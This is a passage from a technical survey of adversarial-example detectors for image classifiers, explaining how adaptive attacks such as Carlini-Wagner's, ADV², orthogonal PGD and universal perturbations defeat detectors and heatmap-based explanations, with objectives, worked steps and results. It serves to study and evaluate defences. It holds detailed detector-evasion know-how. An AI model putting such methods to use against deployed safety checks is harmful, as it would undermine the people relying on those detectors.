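The bottom row may look artificial, but real attacks go further. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four detectors directly, each through its own suspicion score. None of the four used heatmaps. Two judged the classifier's outputs, one measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of clean images, and one was a logistic regression on activations. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUCs fell to between 0.006 and 0.030. The attacked images therefore looked *more* normal than clean ones almost every time. In the example above, an AUC of 0.02 would require a mean of about −2.9.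 Across all three datasets that they tried, no AUC for these four detectors exceeded 0.37. (A fifth detector, trained on adaptive attacks, reached 0.79 on CIFAR-10.)

### Why unseen attacks are a weak test

Designers often address worries about overfitting by testing their detectors on attacks left out of training. Fidel and colleagues concluded from such a test that their SHAP detector generalises well, and proposed a framework modelled on antivirus software that would keep collecting signatures of clean and malicious inputs. ML-LOO's uneven results across attacks show that this kind of test can expose a brittle detector, but passing it is much less informative.

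But the left-out attacks usually ignore the detector too. In their standard forms, FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner optimise only the classifier's output. In the numerical example, an unseen attack might have a mean of 3.5 instead of 4, and the detector would still catch 88% of those images. The defender would learn nothing from this about an attacker who can reach a mean of 1.

Results from another detector let readers compare the two kinds of test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, worked with a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Their detector measures an image's match with 70 general descriptions and looks for unusual patterns. These are its AUCs on CIFAR-10, using one image encoder for the first two rows and a close variant for the third:

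| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same attack in training and testing | 0.986 to 0.999 |
| Trained on PGD, tested on four other attacks | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Attacks that also optimise against the detector | 0.77 to 0.82 |

The detector lost a few points on the unseen attacks and far more on the attacks aimed at it. One of the four "unseen" attacks was a close variant of PGD that adds momentum to the updates. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say the detector still discriminates substantially under adaptive attack. That is true of the AUC, but if the scores were distributed as in the numerical example, the detector would catch only 10% to 16% of the adaptive attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

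Training only on clean heatmaps seems more thorough. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) presents a detector of the autoencoder type described earlier, calls the method "attack-agnostic", and reports that one round of training was enough to stop FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack on MNIST.

A detector trained without attacks cannot overfit to them. But all three attacks in the test were ordinary, so the results still measure average error. The design can also become biased towards ordinary attacks if the defender chooses the explanation method or the threshold based on how well it works on them. And however the defender trained the detector, it accepts some heatmaps, which an attacker can search for.

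Carlini and Wagner tested a detector of this general kind. It used clean training images to estimate how likely an image's activations in the last hidden layer were, and rejected images with unlikely activations. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against ordinary attacks, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher estimated likelihood than their originals. On MNIST it caught ordinary attacks, but Carlini and Wagner evaded it by adding a penalty for unlikely activations to the attack's objective.

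### Ten detectors, ten evasions

That detector was one of ten, from seven papers, that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017. None used heatmaps, but, like the designers of heatmap detectors, their designers reasoned that attacked images differ measurably from clean ones and that measuring the difference would reveal an attack. Carlini and Wagner ran their own L2 attack against each detector, first ignoring the detector and then with an objective designed to evade it.

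Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even in the first test, because the attack was stronger. One detector applied PCA to hidden layers, and its first stage had originally caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, that stage caught 62% and wrongly rejected 37% of clean images. Another detector, a network that took the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, with 28% false positives.

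For the second test, they needed one function that an existing attack could optimise. Where the detector was a separate neural network, they merged it with the classifier by adding an extra class for "adversarial". With $N$ real classes, $Z_F(x)_i$ as the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $Z_D(x)$ as the detector's raw score, which is positive when it rejects the image, the combined scores are

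$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the detector rejects the image, the factor $Z_D(x) + 1$ is greater than 1, so the extra class has the highest score (as long as the largest classifier score is positive). If the detector accepts it, one of the real classes has the highest score. An attack that makes $G$ output a chosen wrong class therefore fools both the detector and the classifier. Since $G$ is itself a classifier, attackers could use existing methods for fooling classifiers against it.

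All ten detectors failed this second test. The table shows how much more the attacker had to change the image for five of them:

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Carlini-Wagner attacks caught when the attacker ignores it | Average L2 change, undefended → evading the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| A second network that sees the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
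| A second network that sees inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Likelihood of the last hidden layer | MNIST | no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement when neurons drop out at random | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The detectors in the top two rows scored nearly perfectly on ordinary attacks, but evading them took only 10% to 13% more distortion. A detection rate of 98.5% was therefore a poor measure of how hard the detector was to evade. Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective group, which is a bad sign for heatmap detectors built the same way.

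The detector in the bottom row resisted attack best. It switches off random neurons, runs the classifier many times and rejects images on which the predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, which used the extra-class method, failed because the variation measure changed by orders of magnitude and the optimiser could not balance it against the other terms. The detector still caught 60% of the images, and on that result alone it would have looked fairly secure. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and looked for an image that fooled them all. This worked 98% of the time. The change needed on MNIST was almost large enough for people to notice, while on CIFAR-10 it was about five times the usual size but still invisible.

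The attacker did not need the detector's parameters either. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute model on separate data, made adversarial images against it, and tested them on the real system. 98% of them evaded the extra-class detector, with only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed on an undefended classifier.

They recommended that designers test against strong attacks, including one aimed at the detector, use more than MNIST, publish their code and report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the heatmap detectors described above came after this advice, but their designers skipped the attack aimed at the detector. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that, across the wider field, other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. They largely blame the difficulty of evaluating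 security.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to every attack within distance ε would yield a classifier robust within ε/2. This result makes strong claims about any detector harder to believe, although the failure of ten detectors does not prove that an eleventh will fail.

The proof constructs a robust classifier from a detector and an ordinary classifier. Suppose the detector accepts clean images and never accepts a mislabelled image within ε of a clean one. Let $x$ be an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from a clean image $x_0$. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of $x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for that image. The search must succeed because $x_0$ qualifies. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x_0$, so its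 label is correct. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but it would still define a robust classifier, and robust classifiers have proved very hard to build.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. This does not prove the claims false, but the detection rates more likely hold only for the attacks the designers tried.

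### AmI and the dispute over its failure

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector for face-recognition systems. AmI examines neurons instead of computing a pixel heatmap, but its premise is much the same as a heatmap detector's. A correct label should depend on features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses, and a label forced by an attacker should not.

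AmI first identifies "witness" neurons for each facial feature. To find them for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. Then they pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which ones changed by no more than the median. A neuron that passed both tests counted as a witness. They repeated this with ten images, and every layer had fewer than 20 witnesses for each feature.

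AmI then builds a copy of the network that weakens highly active non-witness neurons and strengthens the witnesses. A witness with activation $v$ becomes

$$v' = 1.15\,v + \Big(1 - e^{-(v - v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)\,v$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the minimum activation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witness activations in that layer. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. For a witness two standard deviations above the minimum, β = 60 multiplies the activation by 1.18, while β = 5 multiplies it by 1.48. Tao and colleagues state that they used β = 60, which they chose with 100 clean images. AmI rejects an input if the original network and the copy give different labels.

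In tests on seven attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each attack setting, AmI caught 94% of adversarial images on average and wrongly rejected 9.91% of clean images. All of these attacks targeted only the original network.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Tao and colleagues had not published a perturbation budget, so Carlini used the one they gave him in private correspondence, an L∞ bound of 0.01, about a third of the usual size. He picked a wrong label at random, made an adversarial image that the original network assigned to it with high confidence, and checked whether AmI's copy of the network gave the same label. If it did not, he started again. The method eventually succeeded every time, with a median of 25 attempts, and reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%.

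The 94% and 0% results can both hold because a detector can stop most individual attempts and still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% got through. Carlini's term for the attack, "defense-oblivious", accurately describes how he made each image, but choosing the successful ones requires access to the detector's decisions. Tao and colleagues released their code, so an attacker could easily get those decisions by making every attempt on their own computer.

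Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, challenged the result. They reproduced Carlini's 0% at β = 60. But at that setting they could not reproduce AmI's own published detection rates, and had to choose a smaller β for each attack to match them:

| Attack | Published detection rate | Ma and colleagues, β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
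|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative FGSM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that AmI's high accuracy came from tuning β, which the original paper does not disclose. If so, that damages AmI at least as much as Carlini's attack does, since a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming cannot tune β for it. Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that AmI can work, because with β = 5 it flagged all the examples that had evaded it at β = 60, four of which they display.

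They also object that Carlini looked only at false negatives, the images that both networks misclassify in the same way. This is a weak criticism of a security test, because an attacker will submit the images that get through, and Carlini could always find such images. He also compared his result with AmI's published false-positive rate.

False positives turn out to be the problem with their own remedy. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, repeat the argument and report every outcome for images made with Carlini's code:

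| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network right, AmI accepts | 4,241 | 437 |
| Original network right, AmI rejects | 10 | 4,948 |
| Original network wrong, AmI rejects | 10 | 1,320 |
| Original network wrong, AmI accepts | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI caught every image that fooled the original network. But it also rejected 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the network classified correctly, and a detector that rejects nearly every image will catch nearly every attack. The correctly classified images came from failed attacks, so the rejection rate on unmodified photographs could be lower, but Ma and Ye classify such rejections as false positives. Their headline figure of 100% detection at β = 5 is based on three images, which had evaded AmI at β = 60. They did not run a new attack against the β = 5 version.

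The criticism of AmI's reproducibility is justified. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's decisions varied with the operating system and software framework. In small demonstrations, it caught none of four adversarial images on Linux with Caffe and two of four on a Mac with PyTorch. The published false-positive rate of 9.91% is also odd, because it lies between the 0.2% and 92% in the table above. A β between 5 and 60 would explain the published results, and would mean that Carlini attacked a more lenient detector than the one that scored 94%. But he attacked the setting that the paper specified, and neither re-evaluation identifies a single β that both withstands a new attack and accepts most clean photographs.

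## Optimising the wrong label and a normal heatmap together

Carlini evaded AmI by making ordinary adversarial images until one went undetected. A joint attack instead optimises an image for both the wrong label and a normal heatmap. Zhang and colleagues introduced a well-known example, ADV², in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*.

### The joint objective

The attacker starts with a clean image $x_0$ and chooses a wrong class $t$ and a target heatmap $m_t$. Let $g(x)$ be the heatmap that the explanation method produces for the classifier's prediction on $x$. Ideally, the attacker would solve

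$$\min_x\; \|x - x_0\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = t, \quad g(x) = m_t$$

This asks for the smallest change that gives exactly the chosen label and exactly the chosen heatmap. Both constraints are highly nonlinear in the pixels, so gradient descent cannot handle them directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore turn them into penalties and fix the perturbation budget instead:

$$\min_x\; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), t\big) + \lambda\,\|g(x) - m_t\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

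The first term is the prediction loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to class $t$. The second is the heatmap loss, the sum of squared differences between the current heatmap and the target heatmap. The constant λ sets the weight of the heatmap loss relative to the prediction loss. The attacker minimises the sum with PGD, stepping against the sign of its gradient and projecting the image back into the budget after each step. The gradient of the heatmap loss is harder to compute because many heatmaps are themselves made of gradients.

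Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.007 for plain gradient heatmaps and 0.204 for CAM. Even 0.007 gives the heatmap substantial weight, because the heatmap loss adds up squared differences over about 50,000 pixels. After an ordinary PGD attack on their ResNet classifier, the gradient heatmap differs from the original by about 0.14 per pixel (root mean square). Squaring this and summing over the pixels gives roughly 980, and multiplying by 0.007 gives 6.9. The prediction loss for a class with a probability of one in a thousand is also 6.9, so at this λ the two terms are about equally large. An attacker who uses another explanation method or image size has to set λ again.

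Zhang and colleagues found it inefficient to start these updates from the original image. They get better results from a warm start, running about 400 steps of the ordinary attack before adding the heatmap loss. They attribute this to the ordinary steps quickly bringing the image close to other adversarial inputs. When the target is the original image's own heatmap, a warm start probably also helps because the unmodified image already matches that target perfectly, so at the start the heatmap loss can only resist change.

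### One step by hand

Suppose an image has two pixels. At the current point, the gradient of the prediction loss is $(2, -1)$ and the gradient of the heatmap loss is $(-1, -3)$. The attacker adds the prediction gradient to λ times the heatmap gradient, takes the sign of each component, and moves each pixel by α in the opposite direction. For a small step, each loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with the step.

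| λ | Combined gradient | Step | Change in prediction loss | Change in heatmap loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −4) | (−α, +α) | −3α | −2α |
| 3 | (−1, −10) | (+α, +α) | +α | −4α |

At λ = 1 the step lowers both losses. At λ = 3 it lowers the heatmap loss twice as fast but makes the wrong label less likely. The effect on the wrong label reverses at λ = 2, where the first entry of the combined gradient changes sign.

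The problem in this example comes from taking signs. The two gradients agree slightly, and a plain gradient step at λ = 3, in the direction $(1, 10)$, would have lowered both losses. When the gradients conflict, a large λ can raise the prediction loss even without taking signs.

Both gradients change at every step, so no fixed λ is safe. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the worst case, none works for the whole search. It describes the usual result as "perturbation waste", in which the image goes far beyond what one requirement needs while still failing the other. For instance, an image might pass the detector by a wide margin but still be classified correctly.

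### Selective and orthogonal updates

Their first remedy is a selective update, which removes λ. The attacker follows the gradient of the prediction loss until the classifier outputs $t$, then follows only the gradient of the detector's score. If the classifier stops outputting $t$, the attacker returns to the prediction loss.

This can go round in circles when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, since each step undoes the one before. The orthogonal update removes from the gradient in use whatever part of it would affect the other loss. With $\ell$ as the prediction loss and $s$ as the detector's suspicion score, the attacker steps against

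$$u = \begin{cases} \nabla \ell - \dfrac{\nabla \ell \cdot \nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|^2}\,\nabla s & \text{if } f(x) \neq t \\[2ex] \nabla s - \dfrac{\nabla s \cdot \nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \ell\|^2}\,\nabla \ell & \text{if } f(x) = t \end{cases}$$

The same rule works with the heatmap loss in place of $s$. In the two-pixel example, suppose the label is already wrong, so the second case applies. The dot product of the gradients is $(-1)(2) + (-3)(-1) = 1$ and the squared length of the prediction gradient is 5, so the projected heatmap gradient is

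$$(-1, -3) - \tfrac{1}{5}\,(2, -1) = (-1.4,\, -2.8)$$

A step of size η against it moves the pixels by $(1.4\eta,\, 2.8\eta)$. The prediction loss changes by $2.8\eta - 2.8\eta = 0$, and the heatmap loss falls by $9.8\eta$.

The projection doesn't help here, because the unprojected gradient would have lowered both losses, the heatmap loss by $10\eta$ and the prediction loss by $\eta$. Projection is useful when the gradients conflict. If the heatmap gradient were $(-3, -1)$, following it would lower the heatmap loss by $10\eta$ but raise the prediction loss by $5\eta$. The projected gradient, $(-1, -2)$, lowers the heatmap loss by $5\eta$ and leaves the prediction loss unchanged.

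An attacker who takes the sign of the projected gradient loses the benefit of projecting. The signs of $(-1.4, -2.8)$ again give the step $(+α, +α)$, which raised the prediction loss at λ = 3. Bryniarski and colleagues write their update without the sign. Even without the sign, the other loss stays fixed only for small steps, because the gradients change direction as the image changes.

They tested the orthogonal update on four published detectors that nobody had broken before, and the selective update on three of them. None of the four uses heatmaps, but the procedure needs only a suspicion score with a usable gradient. The figures below are the share of targeted attacks that got the chosen label and passed the detector, at a 5% false-positive rate and a small L∞ budget of 0.01:

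| What the detector checks | Success originally reported | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations that resemble a planted "honeypot" pattern | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hidden activations, judged by a second network | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | – | 99% |

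With the more usual budget of 0.031, every attack in the table succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote their own version of the last detector, with a small neural network making the final decision. Orthogonal updates are not always better, as the second row shows, and Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying the attack blindly. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes the orthogonal update from the defender's side, as one of the attacks in a contest where the attacker adjusts the image and the defender retrains the detector.

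ADV² does something similar for one explanation method, MASK. At each iteration, the attacker takes a step to reduce the prediction loss, then uses a binary search to find the largest heatmap step that keeps the classifier's confidence in the wrong class above a set level.

### Which heatmap to aim for

The joint objective does not specify what counts as a normal heatmap. The attacker can try to match the original image's heatmap, match a typical heatmap of the wrong class, or lower the detector's score directly without a target heatmap. These choices defeat different detectors.

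To match the original heatmap, an attacker needs to know only the explanation method, not the detector. The photograph still shows a dog and the highlighted pixels still lie on the dog, although the label is now "cat". The attack should therefore get past a person who checks whether the heatmap falls on the main object. It should also get past any detector that ignores the predicted class when judging heatmaps, such as a threshold on the IQR, because identical heatmaps have identical IQRs. The detector that Zhang, Yang and colleagues built takes the image and its gradient heatmap as input, and both would be almost the same as for the clean photograph.

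But a detector with a separate model for each class can reject a perfect copy of the original heatmap. The earlier four-pixel autoencoder for shirts rebuilt the heatmap (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.0) with an error of 0.02 and the heatmap (0.1, 0.0, 0.9, 0.8) with an error of 0.82. If the second heatmap comes from a clean photograph of a bag, an attacker who changes the label to "shirt" and preserves the heatmap exactly still gets an error of 0.82. Aiming for the first heatmap instead lowers the error to 0.02, and the attack passes.

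A typical heatmap of the wrong class is therefore the better target against per-class autoencoders such as ExAD's. The attacker can take it from a clean image of that class, preferably one with the object in a similar position. But the highlighted pixels may no longer match the image's content, which could reveal the attack to a person or to a detector that also uses the image.

To lower the detector's own score, the attacker replaces the heatmap loss with a penalty that stops once the detector accepts the image:

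$$\min_x\; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), t\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; s(x) - \tau\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Targeting the detector's score is the most flexible goal. Matching a heatmap fixes tens of thousands of numbers, while an IQR detector checks only one, so many heatmaps that look nothing like the original would pass. The score can also include the detector's other steps. For example, PASA and EXPLAINER compare heatmaps before and after changing the image, so matching only the unmodified image's heatmap might not evade them.

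The attacker needs the detector, or a good substitute for it, and a usable gradient through its score. The resulting image may fool only that detector.

| Goal | What the attacker needs | Should defeat | May fail against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image's heatmap | Explanation method | People, detectors that ignore the predicted class | Per-class detectors |
| Typical heatmap of the wrong class | Explanation method, clean images of that class | Per-class detectors | People, detectors that compare heatmap and image |
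| Low detector score | The detector or a substitute | That detector | Other detectors, people |

The first two goals also depend on how close the match is. A trained network may detect small remaining differences that a person or an overlap score would miss.

### How well ADV² worked

Zhang and colleagues mainly tried to reproduce each image's original heatmap. They attacked two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 validation images that each classifier labelled correctly. For every image they picked a wrong class at random and allowed an L∞ change of up to 0.031, or about 8/255. They ran a separate attack for each of four explanation methods: plain gradient, CAM, MASK and RTS. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD, which reached the chosen class every time.

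The distances below are the average difference per pixel between the attacked image's heatmap and the clean one's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Explanation method | ADV² success, ResNet / DenseNet | Distance on ResNet, PGD → ADV² | Distance on DenseNet, PGD → ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% / 100% | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.31 → 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
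| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.26 → 0.02 |

Optimising for a matching heatmap as well hardly reduced the attacker's control over the label, and the classifiers gave the wrong label an average confidence of at least 0.98. Zhang and colleagues report that heatmap distance fell by more than 60% for every method. Plain gradients are a borderline case, since the rounded figures give falls of 60% and 55%, but the falls for the other three methods are between 67% and 95%. In an extra test on Grad-CAM, the distance fell similarly, from 0.22 to 0.07.

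Under ADV², the average IoU with the clean heatmap was above 0.5 for all four methods, which meets Zhang and colleagues' criterion for a plausible heatmap. On ResNet, it rose from 0.21 under PGD to 0.65 under ADV² for MASK, and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS. Two heatmaps with an IoU of 0.65 can still differ visibly. If they highlight the same number of pixels, about a fifth of the pixels highlighted in each are not highlighted in the other.

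The success rates of 96% to 100% measure only whether the attack produced the wrong label. The heatmap results are averages, so they do not show what share of images had both the wrong label and a normal heatmap.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of skin lesions, using a classifier that sorts them into seven diseases. The classifier came from a prize-winning entry in a 2018 competition and had a weighted accuracy of 82%. The heatmap distance fell from 0.15–0.25 under PGD to 0.02–0.08 under ADV², and the average IoU was above 0.62 for every explanation method. A doctor who looked at the heatmap to check the diagnosis would see much the same highlighted area as before the attack. However, Zhang and colleagues offered only example images as evidence that people could not tell the maps apart, and did not test this with doctors.

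Zhang and colleagues did not test ADV² against a trained heatmap detector, although it is often cited as evidence that such detectors fail. They measured how similar the heatmaps were, and their results make it likely that the attack would evade such a detector, particularly one that ignores the predicted class.

They did run a detector of another kind, feature squeezing. It simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of brightness levels, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. These are the shares of attacked images that it caught on ResNet:

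| Simplification | PGD | ADV² on MASK | ADV² on RTS | Adapted ADV² on MASK | Adapted ADV² on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit colour depth | 92.3% | 84.1% | 94.0% | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| 3-bit colour depth | 72.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% | 35.9% | 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 51.7% | 29.4% |

A normal heatmap gave the basic joint attack little protection against feature squeezing, which doesn't check heatmaps. Feature squeezing caught the joint attack more often than it caught PGD in every comparison but one of the eight, the attack on MASK with 2-bit colour depth.

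The adapted attack adds another term to the objective. For the smoothing filters, it penalises any difference between the predictions on the original and the smoothed image. For colour depth, the attacker first finds an adversarial image in the reduced colours, then looks for a full-colour image near $x_0$ that the classifier treats the same way. Detection fell sharply in most cases, although non-local smoothing still caught half of the attacks on MASK. The heatmaps were barely affected, with the IoU going from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS, so at least in this case the attack could meet a third requirement within its budget.

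### Patches that hide from the heatmap

An adversarial patch can change a small area of the image by any amount. The cause of the wrong label must lie inside the patch, and heatmaps usually highlight that area, as in the blackout test of Jha and colleagues.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, designed patches that Grad-CAM does not highlight. If $p$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat g_t(x)$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the wrong class, scaled so that its scores add up to 1, the attacker minimises

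$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), t\big) + \lambda \sum_i p_i\,\hat g_t(x)_i$$

The second term is the share of the heatmap that falls on the patch. This is a looser goal than matching a whole heatmap, because the rest of the map can take any form.

They placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch, about 8% of the area, in the top left corner of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With ordinary patches, 76.3% of the heatmap fell on the patch and the VGG19 classifier gave the chosen wrong label 99.98% of the time. With the new patches, only 6.8% of the heatmap fell there, but the success rate dropped to 77.9%. This drop is much larger than the one for ADV², but it varied with the classifier, and the new patches still succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-34 and 94% on DenseNet-121. For an attacker who would accept any wrong label, the success rate barely dropped. VGG19 kept its original prediction on only 0.05% of images,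 and 2.6% of the heatmap fell on the patch.

Subramanya and colleagues recognised that an unusually empty corner in the heatmap could itself reveal the patch. They made another version that draws the heatmap towards the top right corner to make it more even. This version put 15% of the heatmap on the patch and 7.6% on the top right corner, where a uniform heatmap would put 8.2% on each. The patch was still somewhat brighter than its surroundings, but far less so than an ordinary patch, which drew 77% of the heatmap.

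Patches designed to evade Grad-CAM also stood out less in heatmaps from a second explanation method, which slides a small black square over the image and records how the score changes. On a classifier trained to give better Grad-CAM heatmaps, the patch's share of the second method's heatmap fell from 80% to 32%. That is still about four times the patch's share of the image area, so the second method would probably have exposed many of the patches. Subramanya and colleagues did not try integrated gradients, the method Jha and colleagues used.

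One of their experiments used small changes across the whole image instead of patches. They computed Grad-CAM for the *original* class and tried to move the heatmap away from the object. This does not test evasion, because a detector would compute the heatmap for the predicted class.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far require a new search for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to most images, including ones not used to create it. Subramanya and colleagues made a universal patch for each of 20 target classes. The patch succeeded on at least 84% of test images for 19 of the classes and on 34% for the other, "cow". No patch accounted for more than 4% of the Grad-CAM heatmap.

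Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, made universal perturbations that spread a faint pattern over the whole image and keep its heatmap close to the original. They train a generator network that turns random noise into a perturbation, using the loss

$$\max\big(\ell_{\text{cls}},\, \delta\big) + \lambda\,\|g(x + n) - g(x)\|_2$$

where $n$ is the perturbation and $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ measures how far the classifier is from the wrong label. Once $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ falls below δ, the first term becomes constant and only the heatmap affects the gradient. This is close to a selective update, except that the heatmap term is active from the beginning. In their main setting, $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the class that the classifier considers least likely, and δ is −0.8. For a single image, the first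 term therefore switches off when that class reaches a probability of about 64%.

On ImageNet, the joint perturbations changed the predicted label of 76% to 85% of images, depending on the classifier, generator and explanation method. Two ordinary universal attacks managed 77% to 80%, so the heatmap term did not make the attack noticeably weaker. But its effect on the heatmaps was modest too. These are average IoU scores with the clean heatmap for a DenseNet-121 classifier:

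| Explanation method | Ordinary universal attacks, ImageNet | Joint attack, ImageNet | Ordinary universal attacks, chest X-rays | Joint attack, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.46 | 0.53 to 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 to 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.54 |
| RTS | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

Ning and colleagues describe the joint attack's heatmaps as perceptually indistinguishable from the originals, which seems too strong for an IoU of around 0.5. The pass mark of 0.5 is also doubtful, because the table shows that ordinary attacks exceed it with CAM and RTS on ImageNet, although they are not designed to control the heatmap. A universal pattern cannot adapt to where the object is in each image, which may explain why the gains are smaller than ADV²'s.

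### Vision transformers, text and time series

The classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks. Vision transformers split an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers generally consider vision transformers harder to attack, and introduces a joint attack on them called AdViT.

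AdViT again tries to reproduce the original image's heatmap. To get a stronger signal for the wrong label, it feeds the output of every transformer block, not only the last, into the final classification layer. This gives the attacker a separate set of class scores from each block without retraining anything. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested the attack on several families of transformers with two explanation methods, one that combines relevance propagation with attention and gradients, and one that learns which image patches the network can ignore.

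With full access, AdViT produced a wrong label every time, with up to 98% confidence. A query-only version also succeeded every time, with up to 76% confidence. It prepares images on a substitute model and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which changes candidates at random and keeps the better ones. The heatmaps stayed close to the originals in both settings.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that uses an image-recognition network and a gradient-boosting classifier to detect joint attacks from their heatmaps. It may well catch AdViT images, whose heatmaps are optimised only to match the original. The obvious next step for an attacker is to add the new detector's score to the objective.

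Other detectors for transformers use the network's attention. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report an AUC above 0.95 against each of six common attacks. They reason that attacked images draw the network's attention to different regions. AdViT's success does not show whether this detector would fail, because an attacked image can have a normal heatmap while the attention behind it differs. An attacker would also have to add the detector's score to the attack's objective.

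*AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) also tested a joint attack on text, using seven language models and three explanation methods. The attack sharply reduced the models' accuracy by altering an average of two characters per input.

For time series such as heart recordings, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, argue that PGD's habit of changing every input value gets in the way of a joint attack. A plausible explanation of a heart recording usually highlights one short stretch. Let $\Omega$ be that stretch, $d$ the number of input values and $c$ a positive constant. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a single sign step towards the wrong label gives an expected total score outside $\Omega$ of at least

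$$c\,\varepsilon\,\big(d - |\Omega|\big)$$

Each value outside the stretch may gain only a little, but the gains add up, and the bound roughly doubles when the recording is twice as long. The theorem covers only one step that ignores the heatmap, so it does not show that a joint attack with sign steps must fail. It may explain why ordinary attacks often spread the scores out, as ML-LOO's designers observed.

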